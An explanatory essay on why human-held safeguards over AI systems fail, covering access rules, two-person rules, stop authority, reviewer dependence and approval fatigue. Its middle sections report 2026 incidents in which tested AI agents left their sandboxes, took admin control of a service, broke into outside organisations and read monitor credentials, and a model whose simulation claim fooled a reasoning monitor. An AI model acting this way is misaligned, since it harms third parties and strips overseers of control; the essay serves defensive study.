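# How human-held safeguards over powerful AI systems fail

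## What the human-held safeguards are and what they assume

Companies that build powerful AI systems control them partly through software and partly through people. A human-held safeguard is a control that works only if a person uses it properly, such as having an employee decide which customers may use a model or requiring an engineer to approve a change. Anyone with authority to permit, change or stop an AI system is a key holder, whether that authority comes from a password, a cryptographic key, a signature or an official position.

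Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. A hospital could use it to repair its network, but a criminal could use it to break into one, so the developer offers it only to approved organisations. An account manager can add organisations to the approved list or remove them. An engineer who wants to change the model or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's message) must first persuade two reviewers, either of whom can refuse. A small infrastructure team holds the credentials to the stored model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. One employee is always on call to respond when monitoring software flags something odd, and she can halt the model without asking anyone.

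These safeguards can fail even when the model behaves exactly as designed. If the account manager approves a front company, the model will help that company as it would any other customer. If both reviewers approve a bad system prompt, the model will follow it. Making the model more obedient would not prevent these failures and may make them worse, because someone who should not control the model would get more out of it. Whether an AI system might develop its own aims and resist its overseers is a separate question.

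### Four kinds of control

The developer is fictional, but real companies have similar arrangements. These fall into four kinds: rules on use, authority to change the model's instructions or weights, possession of keys, and authority to stop.

An access rule states who may use or alter a system, and for what purpose. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it added filters that block help with biological weapons. Some legitimate users need to ask about related subjects, so Anthropic exempts selected organisations from certain filters. It vets them by hand, checking their legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. The safeguard is therefore a person's judgement about an applicant. Software can enforce the resulting list, but a login only identifies a user and can't show why they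 want an answer. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted users. It also used a list of approved users to restrict the release of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

In the example, the engineer and the two reviewers jointly hold the authority to change the model. At Anthropic, some changes to the code around the weights and the security systems need additional reviews, and named teams own the most critical parts. The company also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so a model already does part of a check that looks purely human.

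Having a key is different from having authority to make a change, because a key works for whoever holds it. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must present a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This is a two-person rule, and threshold schemes, in which any *k* of *n* key holders can act together, extend the same idea. In May 2025, Anthropic said the protection covered "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights, but not insiders who had such access or could request it. The two-person rule does make it less likely that one hijacked account will expose the weights, as Anthropic claims, but Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop a determined key holder.

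The clearest example of the authority to stop a model is at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which in November 2026 announced Control Room, a central service for cutting off research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identifying number, and a job that runs AI agents must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the service checks that the job still has permission. Output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if the service breaks down, every request fails.

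Monitoring software can send that order, and people get involved when it alerts them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the layered monitoring is meant to let responders intervene before an incident grows. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training in September, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. Up to 18 minutes therefore passed before a person looked, roughly thirty times as long as the cut-off itself now takes. Making the cut-off faster would do little in a case like this one if a person still has to decide to use it.

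Some stops are much slower and are held by an office. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before its release. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The hypothetical developer deliberately requires three people, the engineer and both reviewers, to approve a change to the model, and only one person to stop the model. Extra approvals make a harmful change harder to push through, but requiring them for a stop order would let one absent or unwilling colleague keep a dangerous model running. A mistaken stop usually means some lost work, so it is reasonable to let one person order it.

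### Least privilege, separation of duties, revocation and rotation

The main ideas for arranging such controls are older than the AI industry. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight design principles for shared computers. One was least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access that the task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs could have been involved. In the example, least privilege means that the account manager cannot open the weights and the on-call employee can halt the model but not rewrite it.

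Companies do not always work this way. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone there with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders as well as outside attackers.

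Saltzer and Schroeder called another of their principles "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers, and they mentioned bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. Even so, security engineers inherited the two principles in the form that Saltzer and Schroeder first stated.

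Later practice split the two-key idea into two safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out security practices common among the large AI developers, lists them separately. A two-person rule requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical task, as when two reviewers read the same change. Separation of duties divides work so that nobody can carry out a far-reaching operation alone, as when one engineer writes a change and another, on a different team, releases it. Both safeguards assume that the people involved can fail independently. If two reviewers answer to one manager who wants the product out by Friday, the same pressure may cause both to fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

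Revocation means cancelling access so that the old credential no longer works. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if an owner withdraws permission while someone is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause serious disruption. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, because the system can keep using that result after the permission is withdrawn. OpenAI's 35-second delay is a modern example. It comes from a store of recent answers that helps the service cope with the volume of requests, and the company says it is trying to bring the delay to zero. Revocation has a stricter limit with model weights, because it blocks access to the storage but does nothing about a copy that somebody has already taken.

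Rotation is the scheduled replacement of keys or of the people who hold them. Unlike revocation, it does not depend on someone noticing a reason to act, so it limits how long an undetected attacker can use a leaked password or a corrupted key holder. The Frontier Model Forum recommends something close to rotation when it tells companies to avoid permanent credentials, and Anthropic's expiring permissions have a similar effect. However, every handover is another chance to give a key to the wrong person or lose it.

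### Four conditions for effective oversight

Good arrangements establish who holds authority, but they don't ensure that person will use it well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person supervising an AI system must meet four conditions at once to reduce risk.

The on-call employee needs knowledge of the system, or "epistemic access". She has to know roughly what the model is doing, which risks are present, what she can do about them and what would follow if she did it. Her knowledge only has to be good enough for the task. She also needs causal power, the ability to change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that her workplace disregards by default. She needs self-control, which means that she can choose any of the actions open to her and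 carry it out. She can lose it through severe lack of sleep or a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

On this account, a person with knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible, but is effective only if the fourth condition is also met. A company could therefore justly blame someone for a disaster without ever having had a working safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in which organisations make a person responsible for preventing harm but give them no means of doing so, which creates an illusion of control.

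Sterz and colleagues wrote mainly about people who supervise a system in use, such as a factory robot or a tool that ranks university applicants. It seems fair to apply their conditions to reviewers and key holders too, since they say their definition fits many roles in making and running AI. Their proposal is conceptual, not an experimental finding. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given setting requires.

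Intentions are probably the hardest of the four to secure. Sterz and colleagues found little direct equivalent of this condition in the EU's AI Act, which regulates people's actions rather than their motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop ill-intentioned people from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely. Credentials do not help much either, because a valid credential shows that its user has permission, but not whether the user understands the situation or is acting freely.

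*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same four conditions and argues that oversight itself needs securing, because an attacker can try to corrupt an AI system by targeting the people who supervise it.

### How each failure breaks a condition

A mistake can remove a key holder's power without her knowing. Suppose an administrator sets up a new group of machines and forgets to connect it to the service that stops jobs. The on-call employee sends the stop order and her screen confirms it, but the jobs on those machines keep running. Her colleague's mistake has removed her causal power, and because of the false confirmation, she doesn't know she needs to try something else.

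Misuse occurs when someone uses legitimate access for a bad purpose. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a man who was then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to questions. If they are true, he had access to the tool as an employee, and a check on his credentials would have found nothing wrong.

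A key holder can also meet every condition when appointed and fail one later. For example, someone might threaten a reviewer's family to make him approve a harmful change. The reviewer knows the change is harmful, has the power to refuse it and wants to, but he has lost self-control because another person is now directing his actions. Ditz and colleagues classify threats in the same way. Someone could also get his approval by deceiving him, which would undermine his knowledge, or by bribing him, which would undermine his intentions.

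When an employee leaves, she may keep power she should lose, or the company may lose power it needs. If the account manager takes a job elsewhere and her login still works, someone outside the company can change the list of approved users, and she no longer has a role for her intentions to fit. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep accurate, current records of staff credentials and permissions addresses this case, because a company can't cancel access it has forgotten it granted. But if she was also the only person who could remove names from the list, cancelling her login removes the company's causal power over its own access rule, unless it has already given a successor the same authority.

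## How mistakes in setting up and watching a system defeat its safeguards

People can defeat a safeguard by setting it up wrongly, as when an administrator forgets to connect some machines to the service that stops jobs. They can also defeat one by switching it off for a good reason without replacing it, or by dismissing a warning as harmless. These mistakes need different remedies. A trial run can reveal that a stop button does not work before anyone needs it, but it does not help when everyone already knows that a protection is off. Someone then has to ask what is protecting the system in the meantime. A louder alarm does little when the responder heard the first one and chose to carry on.

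AI companies made all three mistakes in 2026 while testing how well their models could break into computers.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI had placed these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and had set them tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated account of what its staff noticed and decided.

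Around 26 May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team first saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised on a shared internal service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed.

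On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board and moving around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later investigated and found that the agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before.

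Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. The next day, responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. OpenAI let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

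OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

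The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but it didn't mention Hugging Face or hint at its involvement. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage system, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, but the shutdown had missed one version that the company didn't know was still running. Staff later found it and stopped it on 29 July.

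### Whether the warnings justified a stop

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI's caution is partly fair. A cybersecurity test produces attack-like activity on purpose, so an alert about an agent probing a network would not surprise the person on call. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post-mortem by a contractor that runs similar tests, describes the same difficulty. Most monitoring tools flag moves the model is supposed to make, and staff must find the one bad action among thousands that look bad. In hindsight, it is also easy to see the alert that mattered and overlook the others. A proper judgment of the on-call decision should take into account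 how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI does not give a figure.

The defence is weaker for letting the tests resume in July, which looks like a worse mistake than letting them continue in June. In June the responders had an innocent explanation, since the activity came from a test. By 5 July they knew that something had taken administrator control of a company service, which no ExploitGym task required. They seem to have treated this mainly as a software flaw. They fixed the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker, and the tests resumed two days later with agents that had already gone outside their task.

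Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked this part of the story. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Forlini reports that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. What is known about the decisions of May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning matters for the remedy, because better information would have helped the on-call staff if they did not understand what they were looking at, but not if they understood it and were reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work.

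California's attorney general has since filed a suit alleging that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision and then hid information from the public, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejects that description, though he has called the incident a complete mistake. There is a separate dispute over whether management had ignored earlier warnings from staff.

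### The protections OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI normally runs filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous cyberattacks. It turned them off for ExploitGym to measure what the models could do, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. The agents also ran without the system prompts that OpenAI gives its products and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

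OpenAI's later experiments suggest that these omissions made a large difference. With the standard product software and system prompt, the rate at which a model attacked computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. The company calls some of these results preliminary.

The test's design made things worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to use the message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

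Turning off the filters was reasonable as long as something else did their job. OpenAI relied on the sandbox for that, so it had good reason to watch these agents more closely than its ordinary products, but it watched them less. The company already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article about a post that the company published on 29 October, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, were not active in these tests.

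Someone decided to turn off the filters, but the monitoring may have been missing without anyone deciding to omit it, since a company can extend monitoring to one kind of work and never add it to another. A review of the decision to disable the filters would have caught the missing monitoring only if the reviewers had also checked who was monitoring the work.

### A faster alarm and a duty to pause

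In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it later replayed the recorded activity through the system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, Business Today reports. Diario TI adds that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI's engineers also built the new system knowing what had happened, so the replay is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch something unfamiliar. OpenAI seems aware of this problem. It passes a random 5% of the traffic that its first detectors classify as harmless to a second reviewer model, because it is still finding out whether those detectors catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

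However, the 27 June alert came fourteen days before the breach, far more than 30 hours' notice, and the responders let the test continue.

For that reason, the new rules for responders may matter more than the new software. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone who wants the work to continue now has to show that the alert was false, whereas in June the default under uncertainty was to carry on.

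A duty to pause does not help when the responder is confident but wrong. Someone who thinks "it's only a test" may believe within five minutes that he has a conclusive answer. Pausing for a false alarm also wastes research time, so if false alarms are common, staff will have a reason to find conclusive answers quickly. OpenAI has accepted a disruptive pause at least once. Diario TI reports that after a model in training reached the live internet in September, the company paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

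OpenAI plans two other changes to address gaps in the July timeline. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if the person paged does not answer. It also intends to specify who decides whether to pause work, isolate a system or approve its return to service, the last of which was the decision that mattered on 7 July.

### One contractor behind incidents at four companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, and said that neither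 company had known about the open connection.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began searching on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. But while assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search had missed, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

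Irregular, which is based in Tel Aviv, was involved in incidents at three other developers as well:

- **Meta** said that its models had breached another organisation during testing by Irregular. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* notes that details are scarce.
- **Google** confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports.
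- **OpenAI** had an incident in an Irregular environment that ComplexDiscovery lists separately from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

One of the mistakes was a small oversight in naming the fictional company that models were supposed to attack. Irregular normally checks that such a name does not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known website with a matching address. Because the internet connection was on, some models attacked the real site. Irregular mentions that developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, though it does not blame the deadline.

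Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. This does not quite fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents happened in three different scenarios and only one scenario involved the shared name. Anthropic's incidents have the open connection in common.

It is also unclear how far the connection was an oversight. Irregular says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled it in one of its own tests, according to ComplexDiscovery. Since a connection can be correct in one test and a serious fault in the next, people who run many tests cannot tell whether it should be on without a written record of what each test is supposed to allow. Irregular now plans to agree on such a record with its customers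 and to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching website at any time. Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Checking the connection would have worked better than watching the runs more closely. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Irregular says the trouble usually came late in a run, often after the model had taken hundreds of steps. But anyone who had tried to load a web page from inside the test environment could have found the open connection in a minute or so. Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example by carefully checking the connections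 before testing.

#### What a shared supplier implies

If four developers test their models separately but rely on the same contractor, one mistake by the contractor can defeat all four safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the contractor has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. The chance that all four developers have a connection left open is then one in 20. If each developer instead had its own independent 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that all four would do so is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. This difference is typical of a common-cause failure.

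Sharing a supplier has some advantages. On the same figures, the chance that at least one developer has an open connection is about 19% with four independent testers and 5% with one shared tester. A good contractor can also fix a fault for every developer at once. But when a shared contractor makes a mistake, it affects all of them. The record does not show that Irregular was unusually careless. It works for most of the leading developers, so a mistake in this sort of test was always likely to occur there.

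Customers of a shared supplier also depend on it to tell them about incidents. The break-ins involving Gemini happened in May, but Irregular did not tell Google about them until late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but, on the grounds that there had been no damage, did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Even without damage, the information was valuable to other developers, who might have had the same open connection.

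#### When the monitor accepts the same excuse

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It has since changed its mind. Its fuller assessment found that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

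The assessment also tested Anthropic's new monitors on the old incidents. Monitors that can block an action in progress caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most. In that case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI's on-call staff may have reasoned similarly on 27 June, when they traced an alarming signal to a test and let the test continue. An automated monitor can make the same mistake as the people it is supposed to help, so a company should not count the two as independent.

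### A reversed reward and a sleeping team

OpenAI had a much smaller accident in 2019 while training a language model on people's judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues, describes the training process. Raters scored samples of the model's writing, and the process rewarded the model for writing that people would score highly. It also penalised the model for straying too far from natural language.

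A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training began to favour the writing that people would score lowest. Such an error would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while it was optimised for the worst possible score. Because the raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the text it had to continue.

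The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The raters could see that something had gone wrong but had no way to stop the training. The researchers suggested giving them one, modeled on the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line. Waking a researcher to stop the training would also have worked, though more slowly, and OpenAI now has round-the-clock paging that does roughly that.

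### Hawaii's false missile alert

A stop button is less useful once the harmful action has happened. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning to phones and broadcasters across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, investigated and published its report that April.

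A supervisor on the night shift decided to hold a surprise drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing staff, so he was not supervising his own. The night supervisor then played a recorded message that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." One warning officer later said he had believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when the software asked whether he was sure. The software asked the same question for tests and real alerts, and no rule required a colleague to approve his choice.

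The agency's managers knew within minutes that the alert was false, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Staff cancelled the alert early on, which stopped the system from repeating it but didn't notify people who had already received it. The agency had not prepared a correction message, so staff had to work out what kind they could send and then write it.

Afterwards the agency required two authorised officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test, and it wrote a correction message in advance. The two-person rule makes a false alert less likely, but it would not have shortened the 38 minutes before the correction, and in a real attack it could delay an urgent warning. The prepared message addresses slow corrections and has almost no drawbacks.

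A second officer would probably have prevented this alert, because colleagues who heard the same recording told the FCC they had understood it was a drill. But reviewers who see the same misleading evidence sometimes make the same mistake, and a second check often catches fewer errors than its designers expect.

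## Why a second reviewer catches fewer errors than expected

Suppose an engineer who reviews changes to an AI model misses one harmful change in every 100, and her company adds a second reviewer who is just as good. Together they would miss only one in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100) if their errors were independent, meaning that the second reviewer was no more likely to miss the changes the first had missed than any others. But some harmful changes are harder to spot than others, and both reviewers will tend to miss the hard ones. The second may also check less carefully when he sees that a colleague has already approved a change.

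### How dependence changes the odds

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have had formulas for dependence between people's actions since 1980, when Swain and Guttmann described five levels of it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final 1983 edition has the same formulas. In these formulas, N is the chance that the second person would make the error when working alone. The table uses N = 0.01 and assumes that the first person also misses one change in 100.

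| Dependence | Chance that the second errs after the first has | With N = 0.01 | Both miss the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 5.95% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The chance that both reviewers miss an error is about six times the product of their individual miss rates even when the dependence between them is low, and about 50 times the product when it is high.

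*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are versions of a single formula. If *d* is the degree of dependence and N is the second person's chance of error when working alone, that person's chance of error becomes *d* + (1 − *d*)N, with *d* equal to 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 at the three middle levels. One way to read this is that the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake in a share *d* of cases and otherwise reviews the change as if working alone.

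Hiring a better second reviewer may therefore achieve very little. Under high dependence, replacing him with someone who misses only one change in 1,000 still leaves the pair missing about one in 200. Keeping the original second reviewer and reducing the dependence from high to low would make joint misses more than eight times rarer. A third reviewer would help somewhat, but if he depended on the second to the same high degree, all three would miss about one change in 390, which is still far worse than two independent reviewers. The real rate may be higher still, because the handbook links each action only to the one just before it, and someone who sees two approvals may trust them more than someone who sees one.

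### Where the formulas come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of *d* because they gave "believable answers" for nuclear plants, rather than deriving them from data, and called them interim values. They considered spacing the levels on a logarithmic scale, but this made joint errors look too rare. They also tried putting the middle levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but decided that the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. The formulas therefore reflect their judgement of how often people fail together, and can't serve as independent evidence for that judgement.

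The analyst must also choose a level of dependence, and the handbook has no fixed rule for doing so. According to the handbook, dependence increases when two actions are close together in time and place, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a pair of reviewers has low or high dependence, and their estimates would then differ by a factor of eight. Swain and Guttmann say that analysts should use real data instead of the model wherever such data exist.

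Yang and Park report that the field has used the equations without modification for more than forty years. Their preliminary estimates of *d*, based on errors by student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. These estimates rest on very little data. One value of 100% comes from a single student out of 16, who got the first action wrong and then the second. The students were also carrying out successive steps themselves, whereas a reviewer checks someone else's work. The NRC has since developed another model, based on how a first failure changes the circumstances in which people take later actions.

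The handbook's figures are best used to test how much a safety estimate relies on independence between reviewers. If a company's case for a safeguard holds if one error in 10,000 gets past both reviewers, but not if one in 200 does, the company needs evidence about its own reviewers.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by asking, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

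In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

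Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses complied about 94% of the time, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were primed. For these doses, double-checking was not statistically significantly associated with the number of errors or their potential severity. The estimate was imprecise because the nurses skipped or only partly completed the check for just 231 doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with a range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. A modest benefit is possible, though each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study provides very little evidence about independent checks because there were so few of them.

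The results were better when policy let nurses choose whether to double-check. They double-checked about a quarter of these doses, and Westbrook and colleagues found that the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did, and that errors were less serious. A nurse who asks for help because she has a doubt may get a more attentive check than one who only needs a signature. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

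An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. A search of five databases had turned up 13 hospital studies, three of them randomised. Staff carried out the required checks for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study. Only three studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

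*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. If the first checker was equally careful in both cases, the second let through about 71% of the errors that reached him, which is worse than the handbook's high dependence. But the first checker may have been less careful when there was a second, because knowing that someone else will look can make a person feel less responsible. The handbook's formulas leave this out because they treat the first person's error rate as fixed.

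*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 mistakes that a double check could have caught before the medicine reached the patient. The check caught none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step, even though a second person was present. Resuscitation is unusually stressful, so double checks may work better on ordinary wards.

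Some evidence is more favourable. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions community pharmacy studies in which second checks found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, and about half of those errors were potentially significant. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. That seems reasonable, since most of the disappointing results come from checks that were primed or of unknown type.

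### People approving what an AI agent does

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. This makes the user the second reviewer of a decision the model has already made. The request usually includes the proposed action and sometimes the model's reason for it, so by design the user sees the model's judgment before forming their own.

In a March 2026 post about its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic said that users approved 93% of permission requests. The usual worry is approval fatigue, where people who get many harmless requests stop reading them.

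But a 93% approval rate does not show that this has happened. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A careful user might refuse all 50, along with 20 harmless requests that she misunderstood, and so approve 930. A careless user who refused 7% at random would also approve 930, but these would include about 46 or 47 of the harmful ones, making her nearly useless as a safeguard.

To distinguish them, a company needs to know how many harmful requests each user approved. It could find out by planting harmful requests or by having experts examine a sample of past approvals. It could also check whether users approve more readily late in a long session, or approve long commands faster than anyone could read them. Speed alone is weaker evidence, because an experienced programmer can recognise a familiar command in a second. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight in general by how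 far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

A drop in the number of reviews can also reflect either complacency or a change in how people supervise. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Watching can work well when the user can undo a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the agent might delete the only copy of something.

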